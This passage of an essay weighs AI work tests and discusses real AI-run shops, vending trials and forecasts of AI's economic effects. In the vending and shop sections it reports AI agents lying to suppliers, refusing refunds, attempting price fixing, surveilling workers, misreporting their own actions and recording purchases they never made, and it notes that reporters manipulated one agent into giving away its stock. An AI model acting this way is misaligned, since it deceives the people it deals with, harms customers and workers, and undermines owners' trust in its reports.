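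Honest agents can also win. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 won with clean tactics, while Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and refused refunds. The claim comes from Sam Altman, whose company, OpenAI, made GPT-5.5, though he was citing Andon Labs' results. The models also differ in many ways other than honesty, so comparing their earnings can't show how much lying affected Opus 4.7's result.

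The instructions may have made the behaviour worse. In at least one Arena test, they included a threat to shut down underperforming agents, according to hugobowne's page on Andon Labs. An owner who demands $1 million within a few months would put an agent under similar pressure.

Suleyman's requirement that the money be made "legally" would rule out a cartel, but perhaps not a made-up price quote, since the law tolerates a good deal of bluffing in negotiations. A trial therefore needs a stricter rule, with an auditor who reads the agent's correspondence and disqualifies any run that depended on deception. The auditor should also wait several months before certifying the result, because an agent that took payment for 25,000 bicycle baskets and never shipped them would appear profitable until customers demanded refunds.

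### Real customers

Anthropic and Andon Labs first moved from simulation to real trade in 2025, when Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month (Anthropic, *Project Vend*, 2025). Its instructions were to make a profit from popular products, and it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero (quoted in Willison, *Project Vend*). It lost money. Employees talked it into selling them tungsten cubes for a fraction of their price (The Decoder, *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*).

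A second phase used newer models and better software, and added machines in New York and London. Anthropic reports that weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. The Decoder attributes the improvement partly to better software and more bureaucracy, so it can't be credited to the models alone. The agents also remained easy to fool. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reports that Wall Street Journal reporters manipulated an AI-run machine into giving away its entire stock.

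*Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that by June 2026 Petersson thought people could not do much better than AI at running the office's machine. He may be right, but he runs the company that supplies the agents, and he gave no results from a machine run by people. He also admitted that an agent handling many requests at once "gets a bit overwhelmed". When Fortune's staff had an agent buy supplies for a conference, it lost track of several orders, recorded purchases it had not made, and rushed to order everything the night before.

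Andon Labs later opened a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm, and Skyfall bought three online businesses for its own AI to run. Human staff do the physical work in the shop and the café. The table shows the results of the four businesses that have run long enough to judge. The figures for the shop come from Schäfer's *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco*, those for the café from AP's *The barista is human* (2026) and *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026), and those for Skyfall from Stanciuc.

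| Business | What the AI started with | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andon Market, San Francisco | $100,000 and a leased shop | About four months | Just under $62,000 left, after about $25,000 in sales |
| Andon Café, Stockholm | More than $21,000 | About seven months | Under $5,000 left by May; fewer than ten purchases on most days in November |
| Skyfall's first business | An existing business | Over two months | Monthly revenue up 128% |
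| Skyfall's second business | An existing business | Over two months | Monthly revenue 3% lower than at purchase |

#### The shop

Andon Market is the closest real trial to Suleyman's test, because its AI manager, Luna, also started with $100,000 and the goal of making a profit. Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. But running the AI cost about $26,000, slightly more than the shop took in from selling about 800 items.

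Computing costs explain only part of the result. The shop's money fell by about $38,000, and it would have fallen by at least $12,000 even if the AI had been free. Some of that money is presumably tied up in unsold stock, but Luna's decisions make recovering it unlikely. Luna offered a book labelled $25 for $48, and at first it wanted no price tags, so customers would have had to pick up a telephone to ask the price.

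Backlund's explanation fits the distinction between doing tasks and doing a job. He said Luna could buy goods, set reasonable prices and find staff: "She can do all of those tasks individually." According to *When an AI agent opens a new store*, he thought making a profit might need something more strategic.

Besides making commercial mistakes, Luna monitored employees and lied about what it had done in the shop, according to the OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026). An AI wrote the OECD's summary, so the details may be unreliable.

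#### The café

The café's manager, Mona, runs on Google's Gemini. One-time setup costs account for much of the money spent in the first weeks, but they can't explain why the café had so few customers seven months after it opened. On many days in the autumn, Mona's computing cost at least as much as the café took in. Willison (2026) reports in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* that Mona's early orders included 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove and 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The baristas displayed such purchases on a "Hall of Shame" shelf.

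#### The online businesses

In July, Skyfall planned to buy one business and double its revenue in six months, according to Gil. Its first business has already more than doubled its monthly revenue. This is the best result anyone has reported for an AI running a real company in 2026, but it is hard to interpret. Skyfall AI measures the growth over the last quarter but says only that its AI, Steve, has run the business for "over two months", so some of the growth may have come before Steve took over. It also reports revenue, not profit, and an owner can raise revenue by spending more on advertising.

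The second business had been shrinking for five years. Skyfall says that revenue has now stabilised and the business is attracting new customers, which might be a greater achievement than rapid growth in a business already doing well. But there is no comparable human-run business to show what would have happened without Steve. Steve had been running the third business for only a week when Skyfall announced these results.

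These trials suggest that AI can now run a very small, simple business at a profit, at least when the customers are friendly. They have not yet shown that it can build a business among strangers. Three or four companies are too few for a firm conclusion, and many human owners also lose money in their first year.

### Help that the accounts leave out

A business can profit from something its owner supplied, such as the novelty of an AI seller. Andon Market advertises itself as San Francisco's first AI-owned boutique and displays its coverage in the New York Times and on television. An ordinary gift shop would have to pay a lot for that much attention. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the shop except as marketing for Andon Labs.

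Luna lost money despite the publicity, which is stronger evidence against its ability than the same loss at an unknown shop would be. If it had made a profit, though, nobody could have known how much of that profit came from curious visitors. To avoid this problem, an agent should trade under an ordinary brand name, and the company behind it should say nothing publicly about the trial until it is over. The agent should still answer truthfully if a customer asks whether it is an AI.

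The owner's name and contacts can help just as much. Project Vend sold snacks to Anthropic's employees, who wanted to play with the machine as well as buy from it. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) counted seven machines, all in the offices of AI companies or firms close to them, with combined sales of more than $14,000. A famous laboratory could also get credit from a factory that would demand payment in advance from other customers. A fair trial would therefore use a newly registered company with no visible link to the laboratory, and would exclude sales to the laboratory's employees, investors and partners.

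Human work is harder to remove. At Andon Market, the staff ignored Luna's instruction about price tags and labelled the goods themselves. One clerk, quoted by Slashdot, said it was "almost like I'm running the store", with an AI that has a checklist. Pandey (2026) reports in *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* that when Luna recommended dismissing an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, people reviewed the decision and carried it out. In *On Running a Real Business*, an Andon Market post attributed to Luna, the AI says it makes most decisions alone but turns to a human "Board" when a tool breaks or it is uncertain about strategy.

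People should review dismissals, so a test should record this kind of human help and charge for it. Andon Labs already charges its vending agents a fee when its staff help with ordering or restocking. In a $100,000 trial, an engineer working on the business ten hours a week for six months at $100 an hour would add $26,000 to the costs.

A fee for the engineer's time does not account for the value of a good idea. If the engineer says in the second week that nobody will buy the blue basket, those ten seconds of advice may save the business. The record should therefore be public, and any run in which someone suggests a product, price or supplier should count as a joint effort. Skyfall's results so far count as joint efforts because its owner approves the most important decisions.

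The last method is to report only the successes, as with films of robots. A company can try 50 agents, close the 45 that lose money and publicize the other five. As with robots, the remedy is to publish all the results, including those of agents that the owner stopped early. Skyfall plans a public dashboard for each of its businesses, which is a good start, but the businesses are anonymous, so outsiders can't check the dashboards against the companies' accounts.

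### Why the thousandth pass is harder

Suppose an agent finds a folding bicycle basket that costs $20 to make and deliver and sells for $40. If the agent sells 50,000 of them, it makes a profit of $1 million. Then 99 other agents discover the same basket, and they all undercut each other to win customers until the price falls to perhaps $21. If they split the same 50,000 sales equally, each agent makes $500.

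Profit depends on being better or earlier than the competition, so the same AI may pass a moneymaking test in January and fail it in December, after its rivals have bought the same model. A hundred agents may all fail even if each is as capable as the first one that passed. The coffee test doesn't have this problem, because making coffee doesn't get harder for a robot when a thousand others have already done it.

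A related difficulty, which a reader of Hackaday's article raised, is that if there were an easy way to multiply money by ten, one of the people the AI had to deal with would probably take it. For example, a factory making baskets for the AI to sell could see the orders coming in and start selling its own.

The vending simulations provide a little evidence of this effect. Opus 5 averaged $11,182 when it had no AI competitors, but finished with about $7,000 in a July contest against two rivals, according to TechFeed. GPT-5.6 Sol won with about $7,400, and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, came third with about $3,200. The two set-ups differ, so the fall from $11,182 to $7,000 doesn't measure the effect of competition exactly. The fall might have been larger if the agents had not tried to fix prices.

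The first pass would therefore show that one agent had found a good opportunity before anyone else did. It would be little evidence of how many other agents could do the same. And if no agent can pass in 2030, that may be because thousands of excellent agents have already taken all the easy profits.

A fixed target such as $1 million becomes harder or easier to reach as the market changes. The best correction is to give people the same starting money as the AI at the same time and compare their earnings, because both face the same competitors. If the AI earns twice as much as experienced sellers in both 2027 and 2030, it has kept its advantage, even if everyone's profits have fallen.

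### What would settle it

Profit also depends on costs that have nothing to do with how well the AI makes decisions. If computing had cost Andon Market a tenth as much, the shop would have been about $23,000 better off with the same stock, the same prices and just as few customers. A product can also make money without being good. Gizmodo's *DeepMind Co-Founder Wants the ‘New Turing Test’* asks whether the AI's product would help anyone, and whether that would matter if the only goal was to make $1 million.

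A convincing trial could give $100,000 to each of fifty agents and fifty experienced online sellers, all under the rules above. The organisers would spread the starting dates over a year and assign product categories at random, so that one craze could not decide the outcome. They would count only the cash left after all bills and refunds. They would also pay the sellers a fee for taking part and leave it out of the accounts.

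If eleven of the agents passed, luck would be an unlikely explanation. The sellers' results would show whether it had just been a good year for online shops. If eleven sellers also passed, the agents would have shown that they could match experienced people, but not that they could beat them.

The average final balance matters as much as the number of passes, because fair gambling can't raise it. If the agents finished with $180,000 on average and the sellers with $120,000, that would be evidence of business ability even if none reached $1 million. The organisers would have to check that one or two lucky runs hadn't produced the whole difference.

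Each agent should also record what it expects before every important decision. Skyfall says that Steve's proposals can include a forecast, a time frame and a level of confidence, and that Steve later compares the forecast with the result. If an agent gives advertisements an 80% chance of paying for themselves, about 80% of them should do so. One business might produce hundreds of such forecasts in six months but only one final balance. An agent that gambled and got lucky could reach $1 million, but its forecasts would probably be poor.

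The trial would put $10 million at risk, though competent sellers should return most of their half. Skyfall has set aside $2 million to buy five more companies for Steve to run. That $2 million could instead give twenty agents $100,000 each, and if seven of them passed, that would be much better evidence of ability than one company doubling its revenue.

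## Would passing these tests mean a transformed economy?

The economic effect of a machine that passes a work test would depend on what it costs, how many firms use it and how much work it still leaves to people, as well as what it can do. People follow these tests partly because they want warning of how machines will affect the economy. Suleyman expected a machine that passed his test to disrupt the economy, and an older Foresight Institute post suggests that the timing of AI's major economic impact depends on when machines can do human jobs.

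### Judging AI by its effects

Some researchers skip the test and use the effect itself as the criterion. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or a more significant one. Karnofsky worked at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation that was about to make the risks of advanced AI a priority. Since the comparison leaves a lot to judgement, he added a more detailed definition, under which AI qualifies if it meets at least one of three conditions:

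- It could do everything human scientists do, without help, in developing a technology that then drives such a transition.
- It could do the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or that earned over half of the world's wages, without help and at roughly the cost of human workers.
- It is itself a technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that drives such a transition.

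The condition about jobs and wages is close to Nilsson's test, with a passing threshold and a cost requirement added. Under the other two conditions, AI could count as transformative while lacking many human abilities.

Karnofsky meant a larger change than readers often assume. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, Muehlhauser plotted six measures of human well-being and power over recorded history, and they changed much more after the industrial revolution than after the Black Death or the two world wars. Even so, *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) found the existing definitions somewhat ambiguous because they don't specify how much wealth, welfare or power would have to change.

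Later versions make this more precise by using growth rates. In a 2020 draft report for Open Philanthropy, Ajeya Cotra reasoned that the industrial revolution had raised world growth about tenfold, from roughly 0.1% a year to 1%. She therefore required another tenfold rise, from today's 2–3% to 20–30%, assuming people used the software wherever it was profitable. Tom Davidson's 2021 report for the foundation set its threshold for explosive growth at 30% a year, a rate at which the economy doubles in less than three years.

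Judging AI by its effects avoids arguments about intelligence and works even if machines develop abilities in a different order from humans. Developers also can't train a model to fake a doubling of world output.

The drawback is that effects are visible only after they happen, so a government that waits for 20% growth before preparing for job losses will prepare too late. Muehlhauser adds that AI could more or less lock in a transformation well before anyone can measure it. Karnofsky, in his detailed definition, and Cotra, in her assumption about profitable use, both try to avoid this problem by describing what AI could do, but then a test is needed again.

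### What a pass on each test would imply

#### The employment test

Full success on Nilsson's test comes closest to implying a transformed economy, but only if the machines are cheap. Nilsson's scoring rule ignores price, so a machine that does a receptionist's job perfectly for $200 an hour passes, even though no employer would use it in place of someone who earns about $18. The Foresight Institute post made this point about a machine equivalent to "a dull but functional human". According to the post, researchers already had the techniques to build one, but it would cost more than one more such worker was worth.

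A partial score depends on whether the test counts occupations or wages. The imaginary machine that could do all the desk jobs in Nilsson's sample scored 45% by occupation but 20% by wages. The wage score is the better guide to the effect on output because it measures how much employers spend on the work.

#### The coffee test

A robot that makes coffee in any home would do little by itself to change the economy. If it saved a household seven minutes a day, and the household valued its time at $15 an hour, the robot would be worth about $640 a year. A $20,000 robot that lasted five years would cost $4,000 a year before repairs. To pay for itself, it would have to save about 44 minutes a day, so its skill would have to transfer to other chores.

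Official statistics would also miss most of the benefit. GDP includes the sale of the robot but not unpaid housework, so an extra hour a day for a family would hardly appear in the figures.

Passing would matter much more as a sign that robots could soon do paid physical work. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) treats some physical tasks as bottlenecks, meaning that the economy can't grow without limit unless more of that work gets done. A robot that could cope with a stranger's kitchen would start to remove those bottlenecks if it could also learn to clean hotels and stock shelves cheaply.

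#### The Modern Turing test

An AI making $1 million would be negligible in a world economy that produces roughly $120 trillion a year, or about $3.8 million every second. AIs would have to pass the test around 1.3 million times a year, with a profit of $900,000 each time, for the profits to equal 1% of world output.

Even that overstates the effect, because profit is different from added output. If an AI's bicycle basket only takes customers from another basket, the AI's owner gets richer but the economy produces about as much as before. Competition would also make the test far harder to pass the millionth time than the first.

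A repeatable method would matter because it would show that anyone could hire a competent AI manager for a few thousand dollars. Many people with an idea and no business experience could then start a company. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 10,980 US adults in August and found that 19% thought AI could already run a small online business with no employees as well as a skilled professional, while 52% expected it to be able to by 2030. The real shops and cafés run by AI so far suggest that the 19% were premature.

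### The bottleneck arithmetic

Suppose that producing everything in an economy takes 100 hours of work, and AI makes half of that work ten times cheaper. Those 50 hours of work now cost as much as five did before, while the other 50 cost the same, so the same output costs the equivalent of 55 hours. If the freed workers move into whatever work is still needed, 100 hours will produce 100 ÷ 55, or about 1.8, times as much.

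In general, if a share s of the work becomes ten times cheaper and the rest is unchanged, output rises by a factor of

1 ÷ (1 − s + s/10)

This formula assumes that every product needs tasks in the same fixed proportions as before. In reality, people use more of whatever has become cheaper. Economists measure how much they do this with the elasticity of substitution, which is zero for fixed proportions and one if people keep spending the same share of their money on each kind of work. The table shows how the result changes with this elasticity. In every column, workers can move freely between tasks.

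| Share of work that becomes ten times cheaper | Fixed proportions | Elasticity of 0.5 | Elasticity of 1 | Fixed proportions, if that share becomes free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2.3 times | 3.2 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 6.8 times | 7.9 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 9.6 times | 9.8 times | 100 times |

If production requires tasks in fixed proportions, raising the share of the work AI can do from 50% to 90% increases output far more than making the first 50% free. Anyone forecasting AI's economic effect should therefore pay more attention to the tasks it still can't do than to how well it does the rest.

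The desk machine would do work that earns 20% of the wages in Nilsson's sample, and would raise the output of the sampled occupations by only about 22%. Korinek and colleagues put 62% of US employees in broadly cognitive occupations. If AI made all that work ten times cheaper, output would rise to 2.3 times its current level. If robots then extended the saving to 95% of all work, output would reach 6.9 times its current level, and this further gain is the best economic reason to care about the coffee test.

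These are one-off gains, so whether they are transformative by Cotra's standard depends on how quickly they spread. If the saving on 90% of the work took ten years to spread, it would add about 18 percentage points to annual growth. Together with ordinary growth, that would just reach the bottom of the 20–30% range. If it took 40 years, it would add only about four points.

The assumption that workers can move between jobs matters as much as the assumption of fixed proportions. If a laid-off paralegal can't become an electrician, the extra legal work is of little use to a builder who is waiting for wiring. If proportions were fixed and no workers could move, output wouldn't rise, however cheap legal work became.

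### The economists who expect modest gains

Some economists expect small effects because they think AI will save money on only a small share of work. Daron Acemoglu multiplied the share of tasks he expected AI to affect within ten years by the average cost saving on those tasks. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, report his conclusion that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade. Aghion and Bunel questioned some of his choices and estimated 0.7 points. Over ten years, Acemoglu's estimate would raise productivity by about 1%, and theirs by about 7%.

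Acemoglu's 2024 estimate now looks low, since AI can do many tasks that it couldn't do then. His method is now more useful than his numbers, because anyone can redo the calculation with a larger share of tasks.

Jones and Tonetti make a stronger argument that allows for very capable AI. They think production depends on weak links, tasks that are essential and hard to replace with others. Their favourite case is extreme: machines do some tasks infinitely well, while the output of everything else stays the same. If the affected tasks account for a share s of GDP and the elasticity is σ (below one), output rises by a factor of

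(1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Software accounts for about 2% of GDP, so with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, unlimited free software would raise GDP by about 2%. If all cognitive work makes up a third of GDP and the elasticity is 0.3, the gain is about 19%. The simple fixed-proportions formula gives 50% for the same case because it includes the extra output from displaced workers moving into the remaining work. Much of the gap between these two estimates therefore depends on whether workers can change occupations, such as an accountant retraining as a carer, which has little to do with AI.

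The historical evidence for weak links is good. In a recent article discussed in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), Charles Jones points out that US income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years. Electricity, antibiotics and the internet all arrived in that time without changing the long-run rate. A modern desktop has about 100 million times the computing power of the best computers of the early 1970s, yet its user is nowhere near 100 million times more productive. In the abstract of *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones attributes this to the work surrounding the calculation, since a person still has to decide what to calculate.

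But AI can increasingly take over that surrounding work, which computers could not. The comparison is therefore a better guide to machines that improve enormously at a fixed set of tasks than to machines that keep learning new ones. Jones and Tonetti's historical analysis supports this distinction. They estimate that 87% of US business productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened if machines had kept improving but had taken over no new tasks after 1950. The estimate is rough because they asked ChatGPT which tasks firms had automated in each year.

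*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) argues that the disagreement is largely about how seriously to take these bottlenecks. That seems right, though the two sides also disagree about how long each bottleneck will last.

### Slow diffusion

Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, accepts that AI may matter as much as the industrial revolution, but he expects the change to take decades. With Sayash Kapoor he wrote the essay *AI as Normal Technology*, and he restated its argument in a July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*

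His main example is electricity. Factory owners at first replaced the steam engine with an electric one, changed nothing else and gained little. The large gains came when they put power wherever they needed it and rearranged the factory around the assembly line, which took about 40 years. He thinks companies will have to reorganise around AI in the same way and have barely started. On this view, "there is no particular capability milestone that will unlock all of this economic potential." If so, passing any of the three tests would make little immediate difference to the economy.

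He also thinks firms have good reasons to hesitate. His team tested models released over about two years and found that their accuracy had risen sharply, while their reliability had improved by only five or ten percentage points. If an agent with 70% accuracy always succeeds on the same 70% of tasks, a firm can use it for those, but if it fails unpredictably on any task 30% of the time, someone has to check everything.

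Making coding much cheaper may raise software output only modestly. Narayanan estimates that writing and debugging code was only about a third of a software engineer's work, and that the rest was deciding what to build and taking responsibility for it. If AI makes writing and debugging ten times cheaper, the fixed-proportions formula gives a 43% increase in output.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that checking will be the last bottleneck, even if AI automates 99% of the execution. Output could still rise a hundredfold if that 99% became free and everyone could move into checking. If nobody could move, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks was 0.3, Jones and Tonetti's formula would give a sevenfold rise.

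Electricity may also be a misleading precedent. An electric motor could not help redesign a factory, but an AI agent might help reorganise a company, and a new company can organise itself around AI from the start. Past reorganisations were slow, which is a good reason to expect delay but a weaker reason to expect a delay of 40 years.

### When machines can do all the work

Economists who study explosive growth start from the fact that the supply of workers has always limited the economy. A company can buy more machines, but it needs people to run them, so each extra machine adds less output when workers are scarce. If machines could do all the work, including building more machines, this limit would disappear, because the economy could add workers as fast as it could build machines.

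Jones and Tonetti's figures show that full automation would produce explosive growth only if it came with better machines or much more investment. They assume that the economy invests 20% of its output, that $2.50 of capital produces $1 of output a year, and that 5% of the capital wears out each year. If no people were needed and each machine was as productive as today's capital, the capital stock would grow by 20% × (1 ÷ 2.5) − 5% = 3% a year. If machines became four times as productive, it would grow by 27% a year. Full automation would probably bring both better machines and much more investment, because machines would also do the research that improves machines.

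Their simulations depend heavily on how quickly machines improve. If machines in general improve at their historical rate, economic growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075. If the whole economy improves like the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. In that case, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Infinite income is impossible, so this result means only that the model's assumptions would stop holding.

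If people always have to do 5% of the tasks, growth eventually falls back to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, even if machines do the other 95% infinitely well. With an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.3, those machines would still make the economy about 3.6 times as large.

Others expect much faster growth. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post written after a talk by Charles Jones, predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040 because its author expects automation to come sooner than Jones does. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) reviews a model in which growth can explode even with bottlenecks if machines take over new tasks quickly enough. In both, growth depends critically on the speed of automation, which a work test can measure only if it is repeated year after year.

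### Wages after full automation

A transformed economy could be very bad for workers. Foresight Institute quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who wrote that machines might eventually do almost all jobs for less than a person needs to live on, and so earn almost all the income. Hanson complained that economists ignored this possibility while technologists relied on amateur economics.

The usual reply is comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Suppose a machine can write ten reports or clean five rooms in an hour, while a person can write one report or clean two rooms. The machine gives up two reports for each room it cleans, while the person gives up only half a report. Both can therefore gain if the machine writes, the person cleans, and they trade.

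Comparative advantage means that a person will still have something useful to do, but it does not guarantee a decent wage. Suppose anyone can run another machine for $1 an hour, and each machine cleans five rooms an hour. Cleaning a room then costs 20 cents. Nobody will pay a person more than that per room, so a person who cleans two rooms an hour earns at most 40 cents an hour. If machines are scarce and cost $100 an hour, the limit rises to $40. Comparative advantage protects wages only while machines are scarce or while people can do something that machines can't.

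Foresight Institute notes that two parties gain nothing from trade when their abilities are in exactly the same proportions. It suggests avoiding this by building robots whose minds differ enough from ours. That would preserve the gains from trade, but the 40-cent limit would remain.

Before that point, some workers may do well. In Korinek and colleagues' most extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 while physical work stays human. Pay in cognitive occupations ends up 11.5% lower than it would have been without AI, and pay in all other occupations ends up 34% higher. Cheap, capable robots would threaten that gain, so the coffee test matters more to electricians and carers than to most people.

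*How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (Jones, 2026) argues that automation can help workers only if it vastly outperforms them. Under the bottleneck arithmetic, if machines take over half of all work and do it 10% more cheaply, total output rises by about 5%, although half the workers may need new jobs. If machines do that work ten times more cheaply, the disruption is the same but output rises by 82%, so there is far more to share.

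### Revenue, productivity and jobs by late 2026

The revenue of AI companies has grown faster than most forecasters expected. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting competitions, thought OpenAI and Anthropic would have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026. It had reached $100 billion by July. Even in *AI 2027*, a scenario known for its aggressive timeline, the largest AI company had revenue of $38 billion a year in September 2026, while Anthropic's actual revenue was around $65 billion a year. Todd's forecast of $225 billion by the end of the year may prove too high.

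These sums are huge for two companies, but $100 billion is less than 0.1% of world output. Even if customers gained five dollars for every dollar they paid, the benefit would be only about 0.4% of world output. But if revenue tripled every year from July 2026, it would reach $2.7 trillion in July 2029, or about 2% of today's world output.

US productivity growth shows no obvious break from its past trend yet. Output per hour outside farming rose at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, or about 0.9% within the quarter, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). The official release included no explanation for the rise, and manufacturing productivity grew at an annual rate of only 0.3%. Over the year to the third quarter, productivity rose by 2.1% (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*),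 close to its average since the late 1940s.

Todd reports that the best score on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% by September 2026. Forecasters badly underestimated that score, but most of them, like Todd, correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

Low use explains much of the contrast. Korinek and colleagues split the effect of AI into the share of work it can affect, how much of that work people do with it, and how much it helps each time. Multiplying the first two gives the share of work done with AI.

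| | Mid-2026 | Modest scenario, 2030 | Substantial scenario, 2030 | Extreme scenario, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work that AI can affect | 14% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| **All work done with AI** | **1.4%** | **4%** | **12%** | **30%** |
| Productivity gain on that work | 35–57% | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| US GDP compared with no AI | | 1.6% higher | 8.3% higher | 32% higher |

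If AI does 1.4% of the work and makes that work about 40% more productive, the effect should be hard to see in national statistics. The 14% is probably too low as a measure of capability, because it comes from the tasks for which people were already using Anthropic's Claude in late 2025. Todd's figure for use is higher, with AI assisting 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025, but that would still be hard to see in GDP. Anthropic has an interest in how people see these effects, and Korinek and colleagues wrote for The Anthropic Institute, but they publish their assumptions and attach no probabilities to the scenarios.

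Productivity figures may also understate the early benefits. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) describes the "productivity J-curve" of Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson. Firms that adopt a major technology first spend a lot of time on training and reorganisation, which statistics record as a cost rather than an investment. Measured productivity may therefore look poor just before it improves.

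#### Employment in exposed occupations

The best-known studies of jobs exposed to AI come from 2025, and they disagree. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations, including accountants, teachers and software developers, and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. They found no significant effect of AI chatbots on either and could rule out average effects larger than 1%. But they ran the surveys in 2023 and 2024, when the tools were much weaker.

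In August 2025, Brynjolfsson and two colleagues at Stanford reported that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed work, while employment of older workers in the same occupations had held steady. They used payroll records for millions of US workers and compared workers within the same firms, so a bad year at one company can't explain the result. A general fall in graduate hiring by technology firms might explain part of it.

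Both findings could be true. Employers may stop hiring beginners long before they dismiss anyone or cut pay, and an average over all workers would barely show it. Korinek and colleagues say that the evidence on starting wages is also mixed and that the effects on the labour market as a whole have been muted. Hiring in the United States was weak in late 2026, according to Marketplace's *What continued productivity growth might say about this economy* (2026), but interest rates or caution could cause that as easily as AI.

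Narayanan points out that the number of radiologists has grown since a famous prediction ten years ago that AI would soon replace them. The number of translators has stayed roughly stable, even though machine translation was almost as good as human work nearly a decade ago. These examples are a reason not to equate AI capability with job loss. However, pay can fall or work can become less interesting while headcounts hold steady, and the survival of a few occupations doesn't show that most will survive.

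### Transformation without a pass

AI could transform the economy while failing all three work tests. An AI scientist that designed much better batteries and medicines might be unable to make coffee, run a shop or do the other 1,499 jobs on Nilsson's list. Karnofsky included research in his definition for this reason.

Recent results in mathematics make the possibility more plausible. Todd notes that in a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other open problems. No robot appears to have passed the coffee test by then.

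Unlike mathematics, though, most research that changes the economy needs a laboratory. Narayanan gives the example of clinical trials, which can take 10 to 15 years and thousands of patients no matter how quickly someone invents the drug. Korinek and colleagues also assume that physical tasks hold research back. In their model, faster research raises labour productivity by well under 1% by 2030, even in the extreme scenario. They call this a likely lower bound because their model leaves out some of the ways research and automation speed each other up.

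AI research may be the exception, because much of it takes place on computers. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) finds that automated AI research needs two kinds of progress to keep accelerating. Models have to become more capable, or the tasks that only people can do will limit the pace of research. Models also have to become cheaper to run, so that laboratories can run more automated researchers. Without efficiency gains, a laboratory that can afford 10,000 of them this year will still have 10,000 next year, while new ideas get harder to find. A laboratory that solved both problems could soon produce systems that pass the work tests, so transformation might start before the tests are passed.

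AI could also transform the economy by doing harm. Charles Jones points out that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up the risks, because breaking a single link can ruin a chain even though improving one does little to strengthen it. An AI that was superhuman only at software could help someone attack the financial system, even if it couldn't clean a room.

### Observations that would tell the views apart

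The current figures fit several views. Korinek and colleagues say that muted effects could mean that AI will stay modest, or that a much larger change has just begun. Almost all the differences between their scenarios appear after 2027. The table shows what to expect under each view.

| Observation | Modest gains | Slow diffusion | Explosive growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| US productivity growth by 2030 | Around 2% | Around 2%, then a gradual rise over decades | Well above 5% and still rising |
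| Effect of a much better model | Small, because bottlenecks remain | Small at first, because firms have to reorganise | Large within a few years |
| New companies built around AI | Little advantage over older firms | An advantage that takes many years to spread | Rapid replacement of older firms |
| Wages for physical work | Little change | Gradual change | A sharp rise, then a fall once robots are cheap |
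| Robot production | Ordinary growth | Ordinary growth | Robots do most of the work of building robots |

New companies are a particularly useful indicator because they have no old organisation to change. If firms built around AI soon supplied insurance or accounting at a fraction of the usual price, that would show that reorganisation doesn't need 40 years. If they had the same models as everyone else and still struggled, the obstacle would more likely be unreliable AI or work that AI can't do.

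The two views also differ on what would happen if AI progress paused. Narayanan expects the economy to keep changing for a couple of decades even without better models, because existing models already have the potential to change it. Someone who thinks the main obstacle is the abilities models still lack would expect the gains to level off much sooner.

GDP may be the slowest of these indicators. Jones and Tonetti used a simulation based on past business automation to compare a future in which machines eventually do everything with one in which people always keep 3% of the tasks. Income per person follows almost the same path in both for the next 75 years. An observer could better tell which future was coming by checking whether machines had begun to do the remaining tasks cheaply, such as rewiring an old house or caring for a confused patient at night.
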